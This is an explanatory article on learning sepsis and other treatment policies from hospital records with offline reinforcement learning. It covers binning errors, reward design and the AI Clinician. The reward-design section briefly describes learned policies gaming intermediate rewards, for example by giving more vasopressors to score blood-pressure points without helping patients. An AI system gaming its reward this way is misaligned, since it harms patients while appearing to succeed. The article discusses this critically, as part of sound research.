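# Learning treatment policies from patient records with offline reinforcement learning, without a simulator

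## What it means to learn treatment from past records

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records, with no new trials, to learn a policy, which is a rule for making a series of decisions. In medicine, the records come from hospitals and contain each patient's condition, the treatments clinicians gave, and how the patient fared. The policy gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every condition a patient may be in. Researchers have applied the method to mechanical ventilation, the blood thinner heparin, and schizophrenia, but the usual test case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

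### One patient, many decisions

A 70 kg patient arrives in intensive care with sepsis and low blood pressure. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) panel, which writes the international guidelines, suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or a little over two litres for this patient. If the pressure stays low, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) come next. If circulation is still poor after the first fluids, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Too little fluid deprives the organs of blood, while too much can collect in the tissues and damage them days later. Clinicians therefore have to reconsider the treatment every few hours, but the outcome that matters, whether the patient is alive after 90 days, is known only long after their last decision.

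Two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, tested restrictive fluid strategies after the initial treatment and found no significant difference in mortality, according to the review *Sepsis*. The amount of fluid may matter little within ordinary bounds, or more fluid may help some patients and harm others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. A learned fluid policy can reduce mortality by tailoring the amount to each patient only if the second explanation is at least partly true, and the averages alone can't show whether it is.

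Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe such patients in reinforcement learning terms in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They divide each stay into four-hour steps. At each step the patient has a state, s, which is the summary of the patient's history that the policy takes as input. Their summary drew on 47 features, including vital signs and laboratory results. The action, a, is the treatment during that step. With five dose levels for fluid and five for vasopressors, there are 25 possible actions. The reward, r, measures how good an outcome is. It is zero at every step until the last, when it is +100 if the patient survives and -100 if the patient dies. A patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The treatment pattern that produced the records is also a policy, called the clinicians' policy.

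A policy's value is the total reward expected from following it. Most studies multiply a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step that passes before it arrives. Gottesman and colleagues calculated this value for their own patients. With γ = 0.95, an average stay of 13 steps and 21% of patients dying, the clinicians' policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (100 × 0.79 − 100 × 0.21) ≈ 30. A policy under which nobody died would score about 50 if stays were just as long.

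The discount factor γ is a clinical choice because it sets how much later outcomes count. At γ = 0.95, a death at the thirteenth step is penalized about half as much as an immediate death. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) sets γ at 0.7 for its sepsis task to emphasize short-term effects, so a reward thirteen steps away keeps about 1% of its weight.

The last definition is the Q-function, which most of the algorithms use. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of giving treatment a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the patient above, twelve hours in, it would give separate values for another litre of fluid and for a higher dose of vasopressor. Anyone who knew the Q-function of the best policy could treat patients by picking the action with the highest value.

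### The Bellman equation

To calculate Q, researchers assume that the current state and action carry everything from the past that bears on what happens next. This is the Markov assumption:

P(next state | whole history) = P(next state | current state, current action)

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, do not regard the Markov assumption as restrictive, because a researcher can always enlarge the state until it holds. They are right in principle, but with hospital records this works only if someone recorded the missing fact. Even then, deciding what to add takes judgment. For example, Gottesman and colleagues ask whether a patient's response to a vasopressor depends on the last dose, the cumulative dose or every dose separately.

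Given the assumption, the value of a treatment now splits into what it brings at once and what the best course can still bring from wherever the patient ends up:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ stands for any treatment available in that state, and "max" means taking the best of them. Since the same treatment can lead to different next states, the right-hand side is an average over those states. This is the Bellman equation for the best policy.

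To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose the best available treatment has a value of 60 if the patient's blood pressure has recovered and 10 if it has not. Suppose also that vasopressors restore the pressure in seven out of ten such patients, and more fluid does so in four out of ten. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, vasopressors have a value of 0.95 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10), about 43, and fluid has a value of 0.95 × (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10), about 29. The reward for survival at the end therefore favors vasopressors at this earlier step, which has no reward of its own.

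A learner starts without the figures of seven and four out of ten. Q-learning begins with arbitrary values of Q, takes one observed step at a time (state, action, reward, next state) and moves Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side of the equation. After enough passes, the patient's survival or death affects the Q-values for the first hours of the stay. Riachi and colleagues note that, for a table of states and actions, this procedure arrives at the correct Q-function provided the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

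### Learning without trial and error

That condition is easy to approach in a game. The program plays, sometimes making a random move instead of the one it currently rates best, uses the score to update its Q-function, and plays again. Much of reinforcement learning's success has come in games and simulated robotics, where a bad move wastes only computing time.

In the sepsis example, a random action could mean stopping vasopressors in a patient whose blood pressure depends on them, and the learner would need many such patients to make a good estimate. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls real-time exploration in clinical settings "neither feasible nor ethical". Randomized trials also assign treatments by chance, but they choose between a few options that clinicians can defend for the patients in question, whereas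 an open-ended search would try all 25 actions, including the plainly dangerous ones.

What remains is a fixed set of records, and the clinicians who made them were not experimenting. They gave more to patients who looked worse, for reasons that the chart holds only in part. (Anything that affects both the treatment and the outcome distorts the comparison between treatments, a problem known as confounding.)

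Other areas of reinforcement learning use a simulator to estimate the results of actions that were never tried. For medical treatment, a simulator would be a program that predicts how a patient would respond to any treatment, including one not in the records. Simulators are used for exploration, training and testing.

Exploration means finding out what happens after actions nobody has taken. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their sepsis records, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm rated the rarely tried option higher. With a faithful simulator, it would have tested minimal treatment and lowered that rating when the simulated patients did badly. The records contained almost no examples of minimal treatment in such patients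 that could correct the rating.

In a simulator, a policy generates new trajectories as it improves, so the Q-function learns from the states that the new policy reaches. Without a simulator, the Q-function has to learn from hospital records, which contain only the states reached under the clinicians' policy. Researchers can fit a model of the patient to the records and train the policy on that model, as Riachi and colleagues describe, but the model is fitted only to the treatments in the records.

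To test a new policy without experimenting on patients, researchers must estimate its value from trajectories made under the old policy. This is called off-policy evaluation. If experiments on patients were acceptable, Gottesman and colleagues write, "we would simply try our policy on many patients" and average the outcomes.

A study can have a simulator for one job and not for another. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* trains every algorithm on a fixed dataset with no simulated steps, though its set-up includes a program that predicts the next state and reward. For real sepsis patients, no trustworthy simulator exists for any of the three jobs. A cautious algorithm can make up for some of the missing practice by staying near what clinicians did, but no algorithm can recover the outcome of a treatment that nobody gave. Without a test, it is also hard to tell whether the algorithm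 was cautious enough.

### From treatment regimes to deep learning

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied deep learning to it. In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins published *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which deals with workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Ill workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, and those who leave are at higher risk of death. A standard analysis can therefore understate the harm whether or not it adjusts for leaving. Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an effect on overall and lung cancer mortality that standard methods had missed. Blood pressure in the sepsis patient poses the same problem because it results from the last dose, guides the next one and predicts death.

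Robins studied the effects of treatments that change over time. In *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, Murphy (2003) turned to finding the best rules for choosing them. A dynamic treatment regime, or policy, is a list of decision rules, one per time interval, that fit the treatment to the person's changing condition. Murphy's motivating example was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor scored how well a family was functioning. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 home visits in the following semester, those scoring 9 to 16 got eight, and the rest got four. The staff had little guidance on how to set such a rule. Murphy proposed estimating the best one from data, using a version of Bellman's equation that starts at the last decision and works backwards.

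Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, do this kind of calculation for 500 simulated patients with two decisions each. They first regress the final outcome on the patient's history and the second treatment. The resulting rule for the second decision is to treat if a certain measurement is below 312. They then replace each patient's outcome with the one the regression predicts under that rule and regress again for the first decision, which gives a cut-off of 204.

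Two of Murphy's conditions matter for all later work with hospital records. First, there must be no unmeasured confounders, meaning that, given the recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would respond. Second, the regime's treatment sequences must be able to occur in the data. Murphy searched only among regimes that met this second condition.

Randomizing patients at every decision satisfies the first condition by design. Lavori and Dawson had already proposed such trials when Murphy (2005) argued for them in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, mainly because treatments can have delayed effects. Suppose a drug and behavioural therapy for alcohol dependence help equally many patients at first. Therapy may still be the better first treatment, because patients who have learned to use counselling get more out of later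 counselling. Separate trials of first and second treatments could miss this benefit. *A case study of SMART attributes* describes CATIE, a trial in which patients with schizophrenia received one of five drugs at random, and those who wanted to stop their drug were randomized again among five second treatments.

CATIE's design, in this simplified form, has two stages, whereas a sepsis stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues can have 20 decisions with 25 options each. That makes about 10²⁸ possible treatment sequences, and the data cover 19,275 patients. No trial could randomize patients across that many sequences. The intensive-care studies instead used large volumes of routine records, without the guarantee that randomization provides.

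Earlier work included studies of schizophrenia (Shortreed and colleagues, 2011) and heparin dosing (Nemati and colleagues, 2016), and an early sepsis model (Komorowski and colleagues, 2016). In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to approximate the Q-function for sepsis. They estimated that their policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%. This estimate also came from past records; no patient was treated under the policy. The AI Clinician, the best-known system from this line of work, followed in 2018.

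### The MIMIC records

Most of these studies use MIMIC-III, a database covering more than forty thousand patients who stayed in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). It contains roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, medications, notes and deaths, including deaths after discharge. Researchers can access it for free if they complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement, which largely explains its popularity.

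*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the successor to MIMIC-III, covers admissions from 2008 to 2022, with 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people, and records deaths for up to a year after the last discharge. It comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, and the years they cover overlap. A policy that does well on both has therefore been tested on only one hospital's practices, and possibly on some of the same patients twice. Both databases contain data recorded during routine care, and the MIMIC-IV team deliberately left its data uncleaned, including implausible values.

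### The steps of the work

To turn such a database into a usable policy, researchers first choose the patients, the time step, the actions and the reward. They decide whether to describe a patient's state as one of a fixed list or as a vector of measurements, then run a learning algorithm on the result. They estimate what the policy would achieve, ask how far differences in severity of illness could explain the estimate, and look for a substitute for the missing simulator. Clinicians then examine the recommendations, and finally patients take part in a trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence in a similar order but insists that researchers check, before learning any policy, whether the records contain enough of the relevant treatments and whether the causal assumptions are believable. Researchers often mention these issues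 only among the limitations at the end of a paper.

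## Turning hospital records into decisions, actions and outcomes

A hospital database holds timestamped measurements, infusion rates and deaths, but researchers have to define the rewards and decide where one decision ends and the next begins. Most sepsis studies follow the 2018 AI Clinician, which used four-hour steps, 25 actions (five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels) and a reward at the end for survival.

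### Choosing the patients

Nearly all of these studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction. Even at the same Boston hospital, this definition has produced very different patient groups. Gottesman and colleagues studied 19,275 patients, of whom 21% died. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used 18,377 intensive-care stays, with a mortality of 5.9%. Part of the gap is probably because the first study counted deaths up to 90 days after admission, while the second stopped at discharge or the end of an 80-hour window.

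The mortality rate limits how much any policy can gain. Sun and Tang give a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death and don't discount during evaluation, so a policy's value is its survival rate in percent. Their clinicians score 94.09, so a policy that saved every patient would gain less than six points. The evaluation would have to be precise enough to detect a fraction of that gain.

Filters on length of stay further change which patients are included. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) drops stays shorter than 24 hours, leaving 7,501 patients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 25,370 intensive-care stays that lasted between 12 hours and 21 days and have a discharge summary. Very short stays offer little to learn from, but clinicians making the first decision don't know how long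 the patient will stay. A 24-hour minimum also removes everyone who died on the first day, for whom early treatment may have mattered most. Sun and Tang, whose comparison needed stays of at least eight hours, list selection bias among their limitations.

The starting point of the record also matters. Sun and Tang include data from up to 28 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis. Some of the decisions in their data were therefore made before anyone was treating the patient for sepsis, when a sepsis policy would not normally be in use.

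### Cutting the stay into steps

Vital signs enter the record about once an hour, laboratory results appear only when someone has ordered a test, and a nurse can change an infusion at any time. The usual algorithms require one state and one action per step, so researchers divide each patient's stay into equal time windows, a procedure called binning. Within each window, they typically average the measurements, add up the fluid given and take the highest vasopressor dose. If a measurement is missing, they carry the last one forward.

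*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published since 2016 and found that 43 resampled their data into regular intervals. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, give arguments for and against shorter time steps. Clinicians treating sepsis make decisions more often than every four hours, so a one-hour state is closer to what they knew when they acted. Shorter steps would always be better with unlimited data, but with limited data the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable. Lu and colleagues considered both lengths defensible, trained the same algorithm on each, and found that the policy was sensitive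 both to this choice and to the random seed, which has no clinical meaning.

Averaging measurements over time can bias the estimated effect of an action, and can even reverse its sign. In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a system in which an action became more likely when recent measurements were low. They then averaged the measurements over windows of different widths and estimated the action's effect from the averages. With the two widest windows, one of the two estimated effects had the wrong sign, so an action that raised a quantity appeared to lower it. The bias disappeared when actions didn't depend on the measurements. Averaging had removed the individual readings that prompted the action. Because those readings also predicted what happened next, they were a confounder that the model could no longer adjust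 for.

### When the state already contains the effect of the drug

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure falls to 54 at 08:30, and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 09:00. The drug works, and the remaining readings before noon are 70, 74 and 74. The average for 08:00 to 12:00 is 68, which is above the usual target of 65. If a researcher pairs this average with the treatment given in the same window, the data will show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor. With enough such examples, the algorithm learns to recommend the drug when pressure is normal.

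This is temporal misalignment, because the state contains information from after the decision (look-ahead), including the effect of the treatment itself. The policy could not work as trained at the bedside, since the noon average is not yet available at 09:00.

According to a May 2026 news release from Emory University, Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo found the error in about 80% of the sepsis papers they examined, and it led to over- or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states. Shifting the actions by one step corrects the error, so that the summary of 08:00 to 12:00 is paired with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00. Sun and Tang build their data this way.

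The shift removes the look-ahead but does not restore the real order of events. In the example, the vasopressor started at 09:00 is now paired with the summary of 04:00 to 08:00, when the pressure was still, say, 72. The next state is the 08:00 to 12:00 average of 68. The training data therefore show a patient with normal pressure whose pressure fell after a vasopressor was started. The reading of 54 that caused the treatment is included in the later average, so it looks like an effect of the treatment.

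Shifting the data removes look-ahead but introduces confounding. The clinicians saw the drop at 08:30 and acted on it, but the shifted state for 08:00 leaves it out, so the learner's data lack a reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. One can still defend the shift because a policy consulted only at 08:00 would not have that measurement either.

### Frost and colleagues' insulin experiment

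Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in real records. They searched the records of 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions for pairs in which a glucose reading prompted a change of dose. They found 39,342 pairs in which high glucose was followed by more insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which low glucose was followed by less insulin or none, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They then binned the records at one, two, three and four hours, using the one-step shift. The order was reversed whenever the reading and the response fell within one interval. This happened to over 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with the width of the interval.

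Even one-hour steps do badly here, because two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time if the windows start at arbitrary moments. For four-hour windows, the figure is about 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate dose changes into one.

Frost and colleagues tested how this affects a policy by simulating treatment for type 1 diabetes. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US drug regulator accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. The team used 30 of the simulator's virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children), with 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They then trained a policy in the simulator, stopped when it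 was reasonably good but not yet at its best, and used it in place of a clinician to generate the records.

The team prepared four versions of these records: one with the original timing, one in ten-minute steps, one in two-hour bins and one in four-hour bins. They trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning only imitates the clinician, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on the clinician while staying close to the data. The team ran each combination 50 times with different random seeds.

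With the original timing, both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. With two-hour bins they did no better than the clinician, and with four-hour bins all three algorithms did worse. Performance fell by as much as 60% compared with the same algorithm on unprocessed data. Ten-minute steps reduced performance less, but only implicit Q-learning still did modestly better than the clinician. These steps split a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, which gave the policy twelve chances to move into situations the data didn't cover well.

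Estimates from past records did not reveal the problem. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from the records alone (see "Estimating how well an untried policy would do"). The estimates were reasonably accurate for policies trained on unprocessed or ten-minute data, but 1.5 to 3 times too high for policies trained on binned data. The evaluation used the same binned records as the training, so any false pattern that the policy had exploited was also present in the evaluation data. This is worrying because 45 of the 50 studies in the review relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

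It is uncertain how far this result applies to sepsis. The decision times in the simulator were random, whereas real clinicians come back sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated patient also had only a few measurements, so binning may have destroyed a larger share of the useful information than it would in intensive care. Frost and colleagues did not test algorithms that first build a model of the patient. Their experiment does show that, at least for insulin, the one-step shift alone is not enough to make four-hour data safe. It doesn't show whether shifted data are better or worse than misaligned data, because all the binned data used the shift.

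### Shorter steps or real time

Lu and colleagues instead end the window when a treatment starts partway through it, and move any later measurements into the next window. In the blood pressure example, the state would end at 09:00 and include the reading of 54, and the recovery would follow the drug. This solves both problems when there is only one treatment change, but several changes close together would leave very short steps. Lu and colleagues also describe the procedure as rare in reinforcement learning.

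Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, with dose levels scaled to the length of the step. They also tested each policy on data divided into steps of the other lengths, because policies tested only at their own step length would in effect have different test sets. On one-hour test data, estimated survival was 95.8% for the one-hour policy, 96.3% for the two-hour policy, 97.6% for the four-hour policy and 93.3% for the eight-hour policy.

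The four-hour figure looks best but is the least reliable. Its effective sample size was about 26, meaning that the weighted records from a test set of roughly 2,750 patients carried as much information as 26 ordinary patients. The one- and two-hour policies had effective sample sizes of about 47 each. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%. Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, provided the algorithm used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' policy. The pattern changed when a neural network provided that estimate instead. The confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases, so this is weak evidence for any particular step length.

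Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. A stay divided into one-hour steps has four times as many decisions as one divided into four-hour steps, and each decision is another chance for the policy and the clinicians to differ. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

Changing the step length also changed how much later rewards counted, because Sun and Tang set the discount factor γ at 0.99 per step during learning, whatever the length of the step. A reward three days away keeps about 83% of its weight with four-hour steps (0.99¹⁸) and 49% with one-hour steps (0.99⁷²).

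Semi-Markov models avoid this by discounting according to elapsed time. They keep the original intervals between decisions, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = ρ + γᵏ max Q(s′, a′)

where k is the time until the next decision and ρ is the discounted sum of the rewards that arrive in between. As before, the right-hand side is an average over what may happen next, now including how long it takes. With γ = 0.99 per day, the value of the next state keeps 98% of its weight if the patient returns after two days and 40% if the patient returns after 90. An ordinary model would treat the two visits alike.

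In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose clinicians adjust after a clotting test. They used data from four randomized trials with 28,444 patients, whose visits were between one day and three months apart. Weekly steps would have merged the frequent early visits. Daily steps required inventing data for the days between visits. Because the dose stays the same on those days, the learned policy mostly recommended keeping it unchanged. The semi-Markov version made more varied recommendations, closer to the clinicians' own. Fatemi and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding elapsed time to the state, but training then hardly converged.

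The reward was one point for each day in the therapeutic range, so Fatemi and colleagues still had to estimate clotting between visits, when nobody measured it. They did this by drawing a straight line from one test result to the next. Errors in these estimates affect only the reward, whereas daily time steps would also put the estimates into the patient's state.

This approach is harder to apply in intensive care. A warfarin clinic records each visit, so the data include decisions to keep the dose the same. When an intensive care nurse looks at the monitor and leaves an infusion running, there may be no entry. Researchers who count only dose changes as decisions miss every deliberate choice to wait, while counting every measurement includes many moments when nobody considered changing anything. Frost and colleagues could skip this question because their simulator marked each decision. Semi-Markov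 models are probably the best of these remedies where the records show when someone decided, but they are rare so far. Only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

### Which treatments the policy can choose

For the five levels of each treatment, Gottesman and colleagues used zero plus the four quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given. Quartiles guarantee examples at every level, but they depend on one hospital's habits, and "level 3" may mean another dose elsewhere. Sun and Tang used fixed clinical limits instead. For four-hour steps these work out as follows:

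| Level | Fluid in four hours | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

To assign these levels, researchers have to convert different drugs to a common scale. Tan and colleagues, for example, express five vasopressors as equivalent doses of norepinephrine and adjust fluids for their salt concentration.

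The grid discards detail about dose and timing. Its top fluid level includes both two litres and five. A litre given in 15 minutes and a litre given over four hours count as the same action, though a clinician would consider them different treatments. Some recent work uses exact doses instead. *MedGym*, the test environment in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has continuous doses and continuous time. This avoids arbitrary boundaries between dose levels, but no two patients will then have had exactly the same treatment, so the learner depends more on the assumption that similar doses have similar effects.

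The treatments left out can matter as much as those included. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube for mechanical ventilation). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options, the overuse disappeared.

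The same thing could happen with the standard grid, which omits antibiotics, surgery to remove the source of infection, and ventilation. In the algorithm's data, a patient who is deteriorating because of the wrong antibiotic may resemble one who needs more fluid. Adding every relevant treatment to the grid is impractical, because even a third treatment with five levels would increase the number of actions from 25 to 125, with the same number of patients to learn from. A reasonable compromise is to include the other treatments in the state, as Tan and colleagues do with mechanical ventilation, so that the policy can take them into account even if it can't change them.

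The state should also include earlier doses of the treatments in the grid. Lu and colleagues point out that several studies left them out, which assumes that past treatment affects the future only through the current measurements. Vasopressors can have lasting cardiovascular side effects that those measurements don't show.

### Putting a number on the outcome

Survival is easy to justify as a reward because everyone cares about it, but it is a very poor signal for learning. A stay of up to 20 decisions produces a single number, and Gottesman and colleagues note that this often makes it possible to judge only the whole set of decisions. The number is also noisy, because a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment. The learner has to average over this noise with data from a few thousand patients, or a few hundred for the rarer treatments.

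Researchers also disagree about which deaths to count. Xu and colleagues count only deaths before discharge from intensive care, because the policy has no control over what happens weeks later. They worry that a policy penalized for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. But the harm from too much fluid can take days to appear, so a reward that stops at discharge will miss some of it.

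The common solution is to add smaller rewards along the way. Many studies use SOFA, a score that adds up the dysfunction of six organ systems, together with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) has a typical formula:

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above zero] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

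The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three terms penalize persistent organ failure, worsening organ failure and rising lactate. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so one extreme lactate result can't outweigh the final outcome. At the end, survival adds 15 points or death subtracts 15, and breaking a treatment guideline subtracts 10.

Such scores give the learner feedback at every step, but a policy can improve them without helping the patient. Xu and colleagues give the example of a point for every step with blood pressure between 70 and 80. Vasopressors raise blood pressure directly, so the policy can earn points by giving more of these drugs, even if they cause long-term damage. SOFA can instead penalize appropriate treatment, because its circulation component rises with the vasopressor dose and starting a needed drug can make the patient's score worse.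 *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a penalty for vasopressors and, as a separate safeguard, a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L.

A policy may also accumulate reward by keeping a patient stable without improving the patient's health. If each stable step brings a reward of 0.1, ten steps without improvement bring a total of 1. Xu and colleagues propose rewarding changes in health instead. They define a health score Φ for each state and set the reward to the difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), minus a penalty for the treatment. Ignoring the discount, the difference is 0 for a patient who stays at 0.4 and 0.3 for one who goes from 0.4 to 0.7. The score also shrinks over time, so early recovery brings a larger reward, and old measurements count for less than recent ones.

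Adding differences of this kind to an existing reward is an established technique that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof does not cover Xu and colleagues' version, which replaces the reward for survival with the differences. Whether the policy saves lives then depends on whether Φ is right. A language model writes several candidate formulas for Φ, and the team chooses among them by how well each tracks survival and organ function, how little it relies on old data, and whether it favors efficient treatment.

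In their sepsis test, the new reward produced a policy with an estimated value of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on mortality alone and −54.5 for the clinicians. The policy trained on mortality alone was bound to be at a disadvantage, because these values were calculated with another reward written by a language model. A policy trained on a plain SOFA reward reached −13.1, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the new reward's policy. The evidence for gaming is also indirect, because Xu and colleagues infer it from how the conventional rewards scored on their own efficiency measure.

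Tan and colleagues derive the reward from clinicians' discharge summaries. A language model uses each summary to rate the course of the illness from 1 (rapid death that treatment might have prevented) to 5 (survival with good recovery). On 150 summaries, its ratings matched those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' ratings matched one another. A neural network then learns to assign rewards to individual steps so that patients with better ratings get higher totals. Unlike a reward for survival alone, this reward can distinguish a patient who went home well from one who went home with failing kidneys.

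Tan and colleagues compared policies by checking whether patients did better when their actual treatment was closer to what each policy recommended. The new policy's association with mortality was about as strong as those of policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. Its associations with days without organ support and with the amount of treatment were stronger. However, the association with the amount of treatment arises partly by definition, because patients who received more than a sparing policy recommends have received more treatment. The comparison also adjusts only for how ill patients were at the start, but patients who recover quickly both need less treatment and have better summaries.

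In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the main bottleneck in clinical reinforcement learning and that researchers should benchmark and publish it as work in its own right. Results so far support at least the call for benchmarks, because each team still tends to judge its reward by its own measure. A shared benchmark would also need to check whether a reward mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of 14 reward designs in 44,894 stroke patients, the learned policies' apparent advantage over clinicians disappeared when the researchers removed baseline severity from the reward.

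## Describing the patient with a fixed set of states

With more than 40 measurements at every step, hardly any two patients match exactly, so researchers need a rule for deciding which patients count as alike. A simple grid, which divides each measurement into levels, produces too many states to be workable. In his thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) calculates that 45 measurements with 100 levels each would give 10⁹⁰ possible states. Researchers can instead sort the records into a few hundred groups and treat everyone in a group as being in the same state. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the AI Clinician this way in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

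### From measurements to a table

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions in the eRI database, from 128 other intensive care units in the United States. Each admission contributed up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables. The team left out patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, because clinicians were no longer trying to keep them alive. They used 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions to build the system and the other 20% to choose between versions of it.

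The team began by standardizing the measurements, taking logarithms of the skewed variables and then rescaling every variable to a common spread. The grouping method measures the distance between two records by combining their differences in all variables. In raw units, a difference of 50 mL in urine output would outweigh a fall of 0.2 in blood pH, even though the fall in pH is far more dangerous.

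The team then grouped the records using k-means clustering. The algorithm places 750 centers among the records, assigns every record to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster became a state, and the team added two end states for death and discharge. A hospital stay can then be written as a short list of state numbers. For example, one patient in the thesis went through states 116, 116, 709, 313 and 191, and then died.

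The third step is counting. For every state s, treatment a and next state s′, the estimated transition probability is

P(s′ | s, a) = (times a in s led to s′) / (times clinicians gave a in s)

If clinicians gave a treatment 40 times in some state, and the patient was in state 191 four hours later in 10 of those cases, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25.

The team used these probabilities, the usual final reward of ±100 and γ = 0.99 to find a policy by policy iteration. This method starts with a random policy and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of every state under it. It then assigns each state the treatment with the highest Q-value and repeats both steps until the treatments stop changing. The result is a list of 750 treatments, one for each state. For a new patient, the program finds the nearest center and looks up the treatment for that state.

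The team ran this process 500 times, each time with a different clustering, and kept the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit when calculated on the remaining 20% of MIMIC-III.

### What the AI Clinician claimed

On the eRI records, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians' policy at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients actually received them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as the difference between the doses increased.

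Critics disputed the estimated value (see "Estimating how well an untried policy would do"). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to one group of them in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), describing the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. Its design was still in use in 2025, when *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* included clustered states and a table as one of its comparison methods.

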